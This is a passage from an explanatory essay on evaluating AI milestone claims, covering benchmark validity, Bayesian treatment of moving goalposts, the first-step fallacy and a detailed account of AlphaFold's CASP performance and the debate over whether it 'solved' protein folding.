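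Developers can also raise the score by tailoring their systems to the test. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) criticizes competitors on ARC-AGI, the first test in the series that includes ARC-AGI-3, for improving test-specific skills with artificially generated training data. Some submitted hundreds of approaches to see what scored well. A test can therefore become weaker evidence after publication even if its questions stay the same.

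Critics often have to look for such faults after a benchmark is released because its makers did not check for them. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites a count in which only 53.4% of those presenting a benchmark offered any evidence of its construct validity.

Passing several related tests is weaker evidence than passing several unrelated ones. In the example, a pass on the weaker test multiplies the odds by 1.8, so passes on ten unrelated tests of that kind would multiply them by about 357 and raise the probability from 1% to about 78%. But tests of language models are related. *One Capability or Many?* cites work by Ilić and Gignac, who compared 591 models on twelve tests and found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests. A model that passes one will probably pass others, so each further pass adds less evidence. Second Thoughts compares this to a tennis player who wins the French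 Open and then Wimbledon, which is impressive but doesn't make us expect the player to win the Tour de France.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives a reason for caution about treating the correlation between benchmark scores as a sign of real general ability. If a mathematics test correlates no better with another mathematics test than with geography trivia, the scores may reflect only a general skill at taking benchmarks.

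Corrections can also favour the machine. If an irrelevant obstacle makes capable systems fail, P(pass | general) is lower than people assumed, and a failure is weaker evidence against generality. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from tests of whether a model can recognise that someone else holds a false belief. A model may be unable to answer in the required format but still show the ability in the probabilities it assigns to different completions. It is unfair to correct only the faults that let machines pass wrongly and ignore those that make them fail wrongly.

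### When no result could count

The same reasoning can excuse any change of test. If a critic who starts at 1% decides after each pass that narrow systems were always as likely to pass as general ones, the fraction is 1 every time, and the critic is still at 1% after a thousand passes.

The argument for changing a test can be circular. The critic reasons that a system passed, that the system is narrow, and that narrow systems can therefore pass. But people wanted the test to help them decide whether the system was narrow. They had independent grounds for calling Deep Blue narrow, since its engineers knew how it chose its moves and it could only play chess. A critic of a system that attempts thousands of kinds of task needs other evidence. It would be enough to show that the score collapses when the questions are altered slightly, or to build a plainly narrow system that scores as well.

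Second Thoughts comes close to circular reasoning when it says that solving a problem reveals why it was distinct from human-level general AI. That describes what happened with chess well. As a general rule, however, it would mean that any problem machines solve next will turn out to be distinct from human-level general AI.

Bayes' rule also prevents a critic from counting only the failures. If failing a test would lower the estimate, passing must raise it, because the estimate beforehand has to equal the average of the two possible estimates afterwards, weighted by how likely each result is. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites weak results on ARC-AGI and its successor ARC-AGI-2 as a reason to think AGI is not near. According to *Summits and Goalposts*, an essay from spring 2026, leading models took about a year to approach the human level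 on ARC-AGI-2. Anyone who treated the low scores as evidence about when AGI will arrive has to treat this improvement as evidence that it is nearer.

Sceptics need not give a pass much weight, though. The post calls these tests an intentionally low bar. If 99% of general systems and half of narrow ones would pass, a failure divides the odds that a system is general by fifty, while a pass only about doubles them. A sceptic can consistently treat a failure as strong evidence and a pass as weak evidence, as long as the pass still counts for something.

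### Telling a correction from an evasion

Someone making a fair correction and someone evading a result may both say that the test never measured general intelligence. To tell them apart, we have to look at how they arrived at that view.

The most convincing objections to a test are those made before a machine passes it. McCarthy's complaints about computer chess predate Deep Blue's win, so he can't have invented them to explain it away. A later objection may still be right, because sometimes nobody can see how to beat a test until somebody does. Second Thoughts argues that this happened when OpenAI's GPT-4 did well on an advanced school biology exam. Five years earlier, almost anyone would have said that the exam required substantial reasoning, but according to the essay, GPT-4 needed only shallow reasoning and a huge store of knowledge. That may be true. But anyone who objects after seeing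 the result can choose whichever objection suits them, so we should ask for more evidence than if they had objected beforehand.

An objection should also name a testable ability that the system lacks. A critic who says "It's only mimicry" should explain what a mimic would fail to do. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* makes a better objection to AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. It argues that general intelligence means learning fast and that AlphaStar learns more than 2,500 times more slowly than a person. It therefore expects that a human could win a hundred-game match spread over a month by studying how the program plays and exploiting its weaknesses, which someone could test by arranging the match.

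*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists six problems, including continual learning, data efficiency, reliability and generalization. A list like this is useful if each item comes with a test, but "generalization" could cover almost any failure. Second Thoughts was more specific in 2023, when it noted that the tasks machines were mastering required no background context, and that a qualified person could do each part in a few minutes without going back to revise. It doubted that this progress would extend to large, open-ended creative work, and people can check whether newer systems can do that work.

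Even an objection that sounds silly can be useful if it can be tested. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) ridiculed Dreyfus for claiming that a computer-controlled arm could not reasonably be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. If Papert reported him fairly, an engineer could have refuted Dreyfus by building an arm that was fast enough.

Critics should hold people and machines to the same standard. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, what someone does with it on a given occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates the difference with a student who passes by cheating and another who knows the material but fails from anxiety. A critic who suspects something like cheating whenever a machine passes, but never considers that a machine that fails might still have the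 ability, is applying the distinction unequally. The paper regards this as a sign of bias unless it is adequately justified. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) also cites research showing the importance of carefully matching conditions when comparing people with models.

Changing the test is sometimes justified. A model may have memorised every published answer to a law exam, which hardly any human candidate could do, and its mark would then mean less than the same mark from a person. But it would be unfair to require a model to do something that most people can't do either.

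Critics should say what would change their minds, in terms that other people can apply. Aguilera Briones similarly wants a definition of AGI that lets independent evaluators settle whether a system meets it and that resists capture by parties with a stake in the verdict. François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, gave such a condition in December 2024, in a statement that Chollet and colleagues quote. He said we will know AGI is here when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for regular humans but hard for AI. This is awkward to apply, because failing to think of such a task doesn't prove that none exists. But it still commits him to more than refusing to name any condition would.

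The same criteria apply to lowering a standard. A company that declares success under an easier definition than it used before should be able to explain what was wrong with the old one, and preferably should have done so before it had a product to sell.

### The first-step fallacy

Most milestone claims describe a system as a step toward general intelligence rather than as already general, which makes them harder to check. Such claims invite the first-step fallacy, which is treating success on a limited task as the first step on a continuous path to general intelligence. Dreyfus (2012), in *A History of First Step Fallacies*, credits the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel with naming the fallacy and writes that first-step thinking "has the idea of a successful last step built in."

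Bar-Hillel, an early researcher in machine translation, recalls in *The Future of Machine Translation* (1962) how well the work began. By 1952, researchers simulating a program by hand could use a dictionary to replace Russian words with English ones, producing scientific text that an expert could usually understand with some effort. They solved thousands of further problems, and a public demonstration in the United States two years later turned the subject into a contest of national prestige. Yet by one estimate, the output still took about four times as long to read as a human translation. The remaining difficulty was background knowledge. A physicist who reads "slow neutrons and protons" knows whether the protons are slow too, and Bar-Hillel could not conceive of a computer having equivalent knowledge.

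He worried mainly that getting a computer to do something a little was a much smaller step than getting it to do the thing well. Dreyfus also doubted that the research was heading in the right direction. Mitchell quotes Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, who likened the claims of AI researchers to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon, which no improvement in climbing could achieve.

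Bayes' rule can express this too, with the hypotheses that a method leads to general intelligence or that it is a dead end. People tend to solve the easiest problems first, so we should expect some early success under both hypotheses, and the likelihood ratio for that success is close to 1.

Mitchell revived the argument in 2021, listing the belief that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence as the first of four fallacies behind overconfident forecasts. She cites Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson, and OpenAI's early language model GPT-3, which people had described as steps toward general intelligence. Like Dreyfus, she thinks the unexpected obstacle has always been common sense.

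One reply to Mitchell is that many small steps can add up, and Mitchell's own example, GPT-3, now supports it. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on one narrow task, predicting text. Developers have since added other kinds of training, but the models that grew out of that task can attempt an open-ended range of work. Whether or not they amount to AGI, they are far more general than any chess program. It would therefore have been a mistake to dismiss GPT-3 as no progress toward generality.

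This doesn't make the inference safe, because people had described all three systems in much the same words, and those descriptions didn't show which one would lead further. The case for GPT-3 was better because, as Agüera y Arcas describes, predicting text well plausibly requires knowledge of much else. A system is also unlikely to succeed at tasks it wasn't trained for if its method is a dead end, so such success is better evidence than a higher score on the original task that the method will lead further.

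Bar-Hillel himself made the opposite mistake when he went from arguing that early success does not guarantee final success to claiming that final success was out of reach. In 1962 he wrote that fully automatic translation would "never approach" the quality of qualified human translators, even for scientific text, and he called complete automation "wholly utopian." Macklovitch (1995) quotes his earlier claim that no "existing or imaginable program" could determine that "pen" means a child's playpen in a sentence about a box in a pen. Language models now handle such sentences routinely. Bar-Hillel was right that translation needed a radical change of approach, but he dismissed the approach that eventually worked, using machines that learn, as premature at best.

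By the criteria above, though, Bar-Hillel's objection was exemplary. He published it in advance, named the missing ability, and gave an example that any adult can understand and that a program could one day get right. The objection was fair even though it was mistaken, and we know it was mistaken because he stated it so clearly.

### False summits

Hill walkers often reach what looked like the top and find higher ground behind it. *Scaling False Peaks* (Henney, 2022) applies this comparison to Gato, a single DeepMind model trained on 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning images and controlling a robot. Nando de Freitas, a research director at DeepMind, had announced on Twitter that "It's all about scale now! The game is over!" Henney thought Gato was at best a false summit on the right path and at worst a local maximum, a separate hill far from AGI. This is again the difference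 between distance and direction, and it matters because a walker on a false summit should keep going, whereas one on the wrong hill has to go back down.

*Summits and Goalposts* uses the image to defend some of the people accused of moving goalposts. When a language model achieves something we thought was sufficient for understanding, and it no longer seems sufficient, we may have discovered a requirement we held all along but never stated. The essay compares AI to a contrast dye, which makes missing things visible.

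Its first example comes from a seminar on AI companions. A student who knew some friends only through text realised they had all assumed they would meet if one travelled near another. A chatbot can't meet anyone, so the essay concludes that this assumption is partly what makes such relationships friendships. The requirement probably does not apply equally to people. Two pen friends may know they can never meet because one is in prison for life, yet few of us would deny that they are friends. The student could say instead that friends would want to meet if they could, but that is a different requirement and much harder to test in a machine.

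Critics can abuse the idea of a false summit, so the essay borrows a safeguard from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. He called a research programme progressive if the changes made to explain awkward evidence also predict something new, and degenerating if they only absorb that evidence. When Uranus strayed from its expected orbit, astronomers proposed an unseen planet and calculated its position, and Johann Galle found Neptune by looking there. Ptolemaic astronomers, who put the Earth at the centre of the universe, kept adding small circles to the planets' paths, which accounted for past movements without predicting new phenomena.

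The ARC-AGI series is the essay's example of a progressive programme, because each version comes with an account of what it measures and a test that a machine could pass. The two models the essay cites scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 at the time. Astra's much higher score in September 2026 supports the essay in one respect, because it shows that the test's makers had not protected their opinion of AI by setting a standard no machine could meet.

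The comparison with Neptune is less convincing. Galle's observation settled whether the planet existed, but Astra's score did not settle whether Astra is general. By the essay's standard, a group could keep replacing each precise test with another whenever a machine passed it, and the whole series would count as progressive. Chollet's condition at least sets a point at which the series should stop. To match the astronomers, the test makers would also need to predict something outside the test, for instance that systems that fail the new version will fail at a particular kind of job and those that pass will do it well. The essay cites no such prediction.

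## What AlphaFold predicts and how it was tested

In the test that made AlphaFold famous, contestants predict the shapes of real molecules, which laboratories measure and keep secret until the predictions are in. The answers therefore come from experiments, whereas people who design puzzles for machines usually write the answers themselves. Sceptics can still question what success at this test has to do with general intelligence, but they have little reason to doubt that AlphaFold succeeded.

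### Proteins and their shapes

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules of twenty main kinds, that folds into a particular shape. Biologists call each amino acid in the chain a residue. The shape largely determines what the protein can do. DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020), a post about the system's first version, gives the example of antibodies, which are Y-shaped and latch on to viruses. Collagen is shaped like a cord and carries tension between bones, skin and cartilage. Drug designers want to know a protein's shape so they can look for a molecule that fits into it.

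A gene specifies the order of a protein's amino acids but does not directly specify the protein's shape. Sequencing has become cheap, while measuring one structure by X-ray crystallography or a similar technique can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. DeepMind's post announcing the second version, also titled *AlphaFold* (2020), reports 180 million known sequences and about 170,000 known structures, or fewer than one structure per thousand sequences. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports that even for human proteins, experiments had covered only 17% of the residues.

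In his speech accepting the 1972 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, Christian Anfinsen proposed that a protein's sequence should fully determine its structure. If he was right, a computer could in principle work out the structure from the sequence, but not by trying every possibility. Cyrus Levinthal had estimated in 1969 that a typical protein could take about 10^300 shapes. Checking a trillion trillion of them every second would take 10^276 seconds, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. Some proteins fold within milliseconds, so they can't be searching at random either. A prediction program also needs a shortcut, but it doesn't have to be the one that proteins use.

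*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), the main paper on AlphaFold 2, describes two approaches researchers have taken to predicting protein structure. The physical approach simulates the forces between atoms. It is attractive in theory, but the computation becomes intractable even for proteins of moderate size. The evolutionary approach compares a protein with its relatives in other species. It works well if somebody has already measured the structure of a close relative, which can then serve as a template.

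### How CASP works

By the early 1990s several groups were reporting rapid progress, but their methods did much less well in practical use. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, write that some of the successes may have been "postdiction," meaning that the predictors already knew the structure. In 1994 John Moult of the University of Maryland and others started CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, to find out what the methods could really do. It has run every two years since, in roughly the same way:

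1. Laboratories that have just solved a structure, or are about to, give CASP the protein's sequence and hold back the structure.
2. CASP sends the sequences to the competing teams.
3. The teams usually have three weeks to return their predicted structures, and may submit up to five for each protein. Automatic servers have 72 hours.
4. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the measured structures. They know the teams only by number.
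5. CASP publishes all the predictions and analyses, and the participants discuss them at a conference.

The first round was humbling, and the second was not much better. After it, one assessor joked that "failure can no longer be guaranteed."

AlphaFold 2 entered CASP14 in 2020, a round in which 97 groups from 19 countries submitted more than 67,000 predictions. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021), an overview of the round by its organisers, reports that they received 52 proteins and protein complexes, divided them into 96 units for scoring, and sorted the units into four classes of difficulty. The hardest class, free modelling, contains proteins with no detectable similarity to any known structure, so teams have no template to copy.

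This design settles in advance most of what people argue about after a milestone claim. Every team gets the same task, no team can look up the answers, and the assessors have no stake in which team wins. However, the rules allow different kinds of systems to compete. DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 as a team with three weeks per protein rather than as an automatic server, so its results are not strictly comparable with the servers' results.

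### The score and the pass mark

CASP's main score is the Global Distance Test, or GDT. An assessor first lays the predicted structure over the measured one so that they match as closely as possible, then checks how far one particular carbon atom in each residue lies from its measured position. The distances are in ångströms. An ångström is a tenth of a nanometre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction* gives the formula:

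GDT = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

P1, P2, P4 and P8 are the percentages of residues within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions. Suppose these are 60%, 80%, 92% and 98%. They add up to 330, and dividing by 4 gives a GDT of 82.5.

GDT gives little weight to small regions that are badly wrong. If a prediction places 95 of a protein's 100 residues perfectly but puts the other five, at a loose end of the chain, 40 ångströms from where they belong, its GDT is 95. The more familiar root-mean-square deviation (RMSD), which squares each error before averaging, is almost 9 ångströms and makes the prediction look very poor. GDT also depends on the distances used. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* describes a stricter version that uses 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms. The prediction that scored 82.5 could get at most 73 on that version.

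Lupas and colleagues give a rough guide to the scale. A score of about 20 is close to random, 50 means the overall fold is right, and 70 means the structure is accurate both overall and locally. Above 80, more and more of the details are correct.

People judged AlphaFold 2 against a score of about 90. DeepMind cites Moult for the view that a score around this level is informally competitive with experiment. Kryshtafovych and colleagues explain that laboratory measurements contain errors, so even a perfect prediction is very unlikely to score 100. In earlier rounds, the trend in the best scores reached only about 90 for the easiest proteins, and the organisers took this to be roughly the limit. But the 2020 trend began at about 95 for the easiest proteins, which suggests that part of the old limit was due to the methods rather than the measurements.

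Other experts set a threshold higher than 90. Lupas and colleagues require a score above 95 before they call a prediction as accurate as a model built from experimental data. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist at Columbia University who had developed a competing method, uses the same threshold. AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4, which is above 90 but does not meet this stricter standard.

It is hard to show that CASP set the threshold of 90 in advance, because Moult's statement came with the result and the organisers' explanation came later. AlQuraishi recalls in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020) that after the 2018 round he associated scores above 90 with getting all the details right, though he admits that he didn't publish this forecast. There is better evidence that the standard had risen over the years. Kryshtafovych and colleagues note that a score above 50 usually means a correct fold,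 and that the best methods of 2018 had therefore already solved the problem "as classically defined" for most proteins. Hardly anyone celebrated a solution in 2018. If the organisers did change the standard, they raised it, and AlphaFold 2 still met it.

### What AlphaFold scored

Progress at CASP largely stalled from 2002 to 2016. The best scores on hard proteins were around 40 until the 2018 round, CASP13, when they rose above 60. Several leading groups had begun to use neural networks to predict the distances between residues, and the first AlphaFold did this best. It turned the predicted distances into a score for any proposed shape, then adjusted the shape in small steps to improve the score. *A Review of Deep Learning Methods for Antibodies* reports that AlphaFold made accurate predictions for 24 of the 43 free-modelling units. AlphaFold finished first, but Lupas and colleagues thought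 its performance "more incremental than transformational" because it had the best prediction for only about a third of the proteins.

At CASP14, AlphaFold 2 had a median GDT of 92.4 across all targets and 87.0 in the free-modelling class. CASP's *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (2020) reports that about two thirds of AlphaFold 2's predictions scored above 90. The table compares AlphaFold 2's lead with that of the first version. CASP ranks teams by adding up z-scores, which measure how far each prediction is above or below the average for that protein.

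| | AlphaFold, 2018 | AlphaFold 2, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking total, with the next team's | 68.3 against 48.2 | 244.0 against 92.1 |
| Lead on the hardest proteins | About 6 GDT points | 25 GDT points |
| Targets with the best prediction | About a third | 88 of 97 |

The ranking totals come from Senior (2020) and *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*. They cover different sets of proteins, with only the harder classes included in 2018, so they show the lead within each year but not the improvement between years. Jumper gave the figures for the leads in GDT to MIT Technology Review for *DeepMind’s protein-folding AI has solved a 50-year-old grand challenge of biology*. AlQuraishi's count of 88 differs slightly from that of Kryshtafovych and colleagues, who found only four targets on which another group scored higher, but the gap is very large on either count. David Baker of the University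 of Washington, whose team came second, called its finish a "very distant second," even though his new system had borrowed ideas from the first AlphaFold.

DeepMind gives AlphaFold 2's average error as about 1.6 ångströms, roughly the width of an atom. Jumper and colleagues report a smaller error, 0.96 ångströms against 2.8 for the next best method, because their measure leaves out the 5% of residues that fit worst. Both figures are for the chain's backbone. The side chains, which stick out from the backbone, are harder to place. AlQuraishi gives an error of less than 2.1 ångströms for half the predictions when all atoms are included.

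AlQuraishi worried that the median might hide some terrible predictions, until he saw the full list. Five of AlphaFold 2's 93 predictions scored below 70. Three were for proteins whose shape is influenced by neighbouring molecules in a larger complex, which CASP had not told the teams about. The other two were for structures that laboratories had measured by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), a technique often used on flexible proteins. For one of those, Kryshtafovych and colleagues write, the best predictions agreed better with the raw laboratory data than the official structure did. When predictions are this accurate, a low score may result from errors in the official structure.

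The results were good enough to arouse suspicion. In August 2020, when the assessors still knew AlphaFold 2 only as group 427, one of them, Nick Grishin, said that "either this group is close to solving the folding problem or they cheated somehow." Lupas's laboratory was able to check. It had X-ray data on a protein from the membrane of a microbe and had failed for almost ten years to turn the data into a structure. Nobody knew the structure, so it could not have been leaked. The researchers used group 427's prediction as a starting point and solved the structure readily. Other teams' predictions had the right overall fold but too many local errors to help much. This result is much more like the discovery of Neptune than a high score on a puzzle is, because the prediction led the researchers to something they had been unable to find.

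CASP uses a fairly small and deliberately difficult selection of proteins, so Jumper and colleagues also tested whether AlphaFold 2's accuracy would carry over to ordinary ones. They used 3,144 protein chains that laboratories had published after the cut-off date for its training data, leaving out those that closely resembled older structures. The median error was 1.46 ångströms, which is still very accurate but higher than the 0.96 at CASP. The error was higher partly because the researchers scored whole chains, so a mistake about how two sections fit together affected the score for the entire chain.

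### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold 2 starts with the sequences of related proteins. Proteins in different species often descend from a common ancestor, and they tend to keep the same shape while their sequences change. Suppose residues 20 and 75 touch in the folded protein. A mutation that makes residue 20 bulkier may do damage unless residue 75 becomes smaller, so over millions of years the two positions tend to change together. If two positions vary together across thousands of aligned sequences, the residues there are probably close to each other in the folded protein.

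Standard search software therefore looks for related sequences in large databases, one of which holds about 2.2 billion sequences. It arranges the matches in a grid with a row for each sequence and a column for each position. AlphaFold 2 keeps a second grid, the pair representation, with a cell for every pair of residues. A protein of 300 residues has 90,000 cells, and each holds a set of numbers about how the two residues relate. The system can also use a few known structures of related proteins as templates.

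Both grids then pass through the Evoformer, a stack of 48 neural-network blocks. Each block uses patterns in the related sequences to update the numbers in the pair grid, and the pair grid in turn affects which positions in the sequences the network compares. It makes these comparisons with attention, a technique from language processing that gives some pieces of information more weight than others. The Evoformer also updates the pair grid using triangles of residues. If residue A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 4 from C, then A can't be more than 9 from C. So each of these updates to the numbers for A and C uses the numbers for A and B and for B and C.

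The structure module then builds the shape. It treats each residue as a rigid piece with a position and an orientation. All the pieces start at the same point, facing the same way, and the module moves and turns them over several rounds. It lets neighbouring pieces separate temporarily so that a correction in the middle of the chain doesn't swing the rest of the protein around. The module's main tool is invariant point attention, which uses the pieces' positions in space and gives the same result however the whole protein is turned. Small additional networks set the side-chain angles, and conventional physics software makes final adjustments to the bonds.

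AlphaFold 2 then feeds its result back in and repeats the whole process, which its designers call recycling. In the CASP14 tests it made four passes. To see the intermediate steps, Jumper and colleagues trained an extra structure module for each of the 48 blocks and obtained 192 intermediate structures per protein. For one bacterial protein, the network found the right structure within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a protein of the virus that causes Covid-19, it rearranged the pieces repeatedly and needed nearly its full depth.

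AlphaFold 2 also gives each residue a confidence score, which estimates how accurately it has placed that part of the protein. On 10,795 chains newer than the training data, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.76. A biologist interested in one part of a protein can therefore get a fair idea of whether the prediction for that part is reliable.

### Which parts are about proteins

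Some of this machinery is useful only for proteins, and some came from research on language and images. To find out how much each part contributes, researchers run ablations, in which they remove one part and measure how much worse the system performs. The table combines findings from Jumper and colleagues with those in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* (AlQuraishi, 2021). AlQuraishi had reviewed their paper before publication.

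| Part | Where the idea comes from | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Related sequences | Protein biology | Removing two large databases cost 6.1 GDT points on average |
| Triangle updates | Geometry | Either of two versions works well alone, but both together work better |
| Invariant point attention | Attention, adapted to the protein backbone | Very little, if recycling stays |
| Recycling | Related to methods in computer vision | Very little, if invariant point attention stays |
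| Filling in hidden parts of the sequences during training | Language models | A substantial loss for proteins with few known relatives |
| Training on its own predictions | General machine learning | Considerably lower accuracy |
| Final physics clean-up | Physics | No loss of accuracy, but some impossible bonds remain |

AlphaFold 2's accuracy drops substantially when a protein has fewer than about 30 related sequences, while having more than 100 adds little. Removing either of the two sequence databases lowered accuracy by less than one point, because they overlap. Removing both hardly affected most proteins, but a few lost more than 20 points. AlphaFold 2 can't do much with a protein's own sequence alone, and because it also needs related sequences, its task is somewhat easier than the one Anfinsen's hypothesis describes.

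No single technique explains AlphaFold's performance. AlQuraishi was shocked by how little it dropped without invariant point attention, which many outsiders had expected to be the key. It dropped considerably only when DeepMind also removed recycling, so each seems able to make up for much of the loss of the other. His reading may be slightly too simple, since Jumper and colleagues write that recycling "contributes markedly to accuracy," and a reader of his post pointed out that the published chart seemed to show a sizeable loss without it.

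The table's second column is a simplification, because DeepMind's engineers put much of their knowledge of proteins into how they arranged general techniques. For example, the Evoformer doesn't force the three sides of a triangle to be consistent. The engineers only made it easy for information to pass between them, and the network learned the rest from data. It learned some chemistry in the same way, and builds hydrogen bonds correctly although nobody gave it a rule for scoring them. Voss and Jovanović complain that the intelligence in narrow AI belongs mostly to the programmer. This is only partly true of AlphaFold 2, because its engineers chose to use triangles but left the network to learn how to work out protein shapes.

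Many experts had expected physics to play a larger role. CASP added a category for refining rough predictions in 2008 because its organisers believed that simulating the forces between atoms would be essential for atomic accuracy. Kryshtafovych and colleagues now say the 2020 results suggest this belief was wrong. A similar discovery had made chess less interesting as a test, but CASP remained interesting because biologists want the structures themselves. A high GDT is close to a direct measurement of what they need. It becomes a proxy only when somebody cites it as evidence of a wider ability, such as understanding how proteins fold or being generally intelligent.

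### Data, computing and AlphaFold 3

DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on about 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, and on large databases of sequences with unknown structures. All the archive structures used for training were public by 30 April 2018, two years before CASP14 began. An early version of the network predicted structures for about 356,000 more sequences, and the final version drew three quarters of its training examples from those predictions. The archive took decades of laboratory work and, as Lupas and colleagues point out, many billions of dollars of public money, and few other scientific problems have so many reliable answers to train on.

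DeepMind used relatively little computing power, running 128 cores of its specialised chips for a few weeks. It equates these to between 100 and 200 graphics processors. AlQuraishi had expected the company to rely on sheer computing power, but concluded that careful software engineering had made this unnecessary. He guessed that academic researchers would have needed at least another five or six years to get as far.

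AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, has a simpler version of the Evoformer that relies less on related sequences. It replaces the structure module with a diffusion model, a technique also used in image generators, which starts with randomly scattered atoms and removes the randomness step by step. Because AlphaFold 3 positions individual atoms and not only amino acids, it can also predict structures that include DNA, RNA and the small molecules used as drugs.

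This made AlphaFold much broader but only slightly better at proteins. *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* (Elofsson, 2025) compared AlphaFold 3 with methods based on its predecessor in the 2024 round. AlphaFold 3 did slightly better on protein complexes, but the difference disappeared when researchers used AlphaFold 2 to generate a very large number of candidates and chose among them. In the official ranking, AlphaFold 3's server beat AlphaFold 2 only on the easier targets. By then, variants of AlphaFold dominated most of the competition. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) says that the early rounds tested whether prediction methods were useful at all, while the recent ones mostly test how close biologists are to not needing experiments.

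## What "solving protein folding" left unsolved

After AlphaFold 2's success at CASP, many people said it had solved protein folding, and biologists spent the next two years arguing about whether that was true. They agreed on most of the facts, and much of the disagreement arose because "the protein folding problem" had referred to three different questions for decades.

### Three questions with one name

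The protein folding problem dates from around 1960, when biologists first saw detailed protein structures and found them much less regular than they had expected. *The Protein Folding Problem* (Dill, Ozkan and colleagues, 2008) divides it into the folding code, the folding process and structure prediction.

The folding code is the balance of forces that makes one shape the most stable for a given sequence. Dill and colleagues think the dominant force comes from amino acids that avoid water, which gather on the inside as the chain balls up. In some experiments, researchers jumbled a protein's sequence but kept its pattern of water-avoiding and water-loving amino acids, and the chain still folded into the expected shape. The weaker forces matter too, because a folded protein is only about 5 to 10 kilocalories per mole more stable than the unfolded chain, and a single hydrogen bond is worth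 roughly 1 to 4. A small error in calculating the forces could therefore make the wrong shape appear most stable.

The folding process is how a protein chain reaches its shape. Some proteins fold in microseconds, and folding speeds vary by a factor of more than 100 million. Dill and MacCallum (2012), in *The Protein-Folding Problem, 50 Years On*, explain that a chain seems to form local pieces such as helices and turns first and then assemble them, so it never tries most of the possible shapes. They still consider the mechanism unknown, meaning that no general account explains, before any experiment, why one protein folds by a different route or at a different speed from another.

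Structure prediction concerns only a protein's final shape, which is what CASP tests. The score doesn't depend on whether entrants can explain which forces hold the shape together, or on whether their program reached it by steps a real protein could take.

Using one name for all three questions made more sense when people expected to answer them together. *The protein folding problem* (Dill, Ozkan and colleagues, 2007) describes a conjecture, probably Robert Baldwin's, that learning how proteins fold might lead to fast programs for predicting their shapes. AlQuraishi, who released a deep-learning model in 2018, recalls in *Did AI Solve the Protein-Folding Problem?* (McDonough, 2024) that colleagues found the approach "kind of cute" but thought it would ultimately need physics. If they had been right, a high CASP score would have been good evidence that somebody understood folding. AlphaFold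 2 got a high score without anyone having to answer the other two questions, much as Deep Blue won at chess without general intelligence.

### From "structure prediction" to "protein folding"

CASP and DeepMind both announced the result on 30 November 2020, and the CASP organisers' claim was fairly narrow. In CASP's press release, organiser Andriy Kryshtafovych said that the problem had been "largely solved for single proteins" and that researchers could now develop methods for complexes, in which several proteins join together. A note to editors called complexes "a next frontier." The organisers wrote throughout about the shapes of proteins. Only Janet Thornton, a biologist with no connection to CASP or DeepMind, mentioned folding in the release. She described how proteins fold as one of biology's biggest mysteries and welcomed its solution.

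In its own post, DeepMind gave structure prediction the name that covers all three questions. Figuring out what shapes proteins fold into, the company wrote, "is known as the 'protein folding problem.'" Moult did something similar in a comment that DeepMind printed, describing the problem as "how do proteins fold up." But DeepMind did define its term, and a careful reader could tell that it meant prediction. It also listed what remained to be learned, including how proteins form complexes, how they interact with DNA, RNA and small molecules, and exactly where all the side chains go.

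Headlines left out the definition, as in SiliconANGLE's *Google’s DeepMind solves the ‘protein folding problem,’ one of biology’s biggest challenges* (2020). MIT Technology Review credited a "protein-folding AI" with solving a grand challenge. Scientific American's *DeepMind’s AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures* was more careful, although McDonough quotes another headline from the same magazine in which one of the biggest problems in biology "has finally been solved."

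The confusion between predicting protein structures and understanding how proteins fold predates DeepMind's work. In 2005, *Science* included protein folding in a list of 125 unsolved questions. The entry, which Dill and colleagues quote, begins with "Can we predict how proteins will fold?", followed by a complaint that a computer needs 30 years to do what a protein does in microseconds. It treats prediction and the speed of folding as one puzzle. Anyone who had learned about the problem from such a list could reasonably have concluded in 2020 that biologists now understood how proteins fold.

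### The dispute over "solved"

Stephen Curry, a structural biologist, objected within two days. In *No, DeepMind has not solved protein folding* (2020), he pointed out that only two thirds of AlphaFold 2's predictions were comparable to experiment and that nobody could tell which ones until the experimental structures were available. He also expected difficulties with complexes and with folds rare among known structures. For drug design, he wanted confidence in the position of each atom to within about 0.3 ångströms, while AlphaFold 2's best prediction had an error of 0.9 ångströms across all atoms.

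Ten days later Curry deleted the satnav joke and recommended AlQuraishi's assessment, saying AlQuraishi knew the territory much better than he did. He explained that the joke had missed the more important point that a prediction's GDT score broadly reflects how well it matches the experimental structure. This doesn't really answer his objection, because assessors need the experimental structure to calculate the score, and a biologist with a new protein doesn't have one. A better answer is AlphaFold 2's own confidence score, which Jumper and colleagues tested the following year. Curry's worry was reasonable when he raised it, but later evidence removed most of it.

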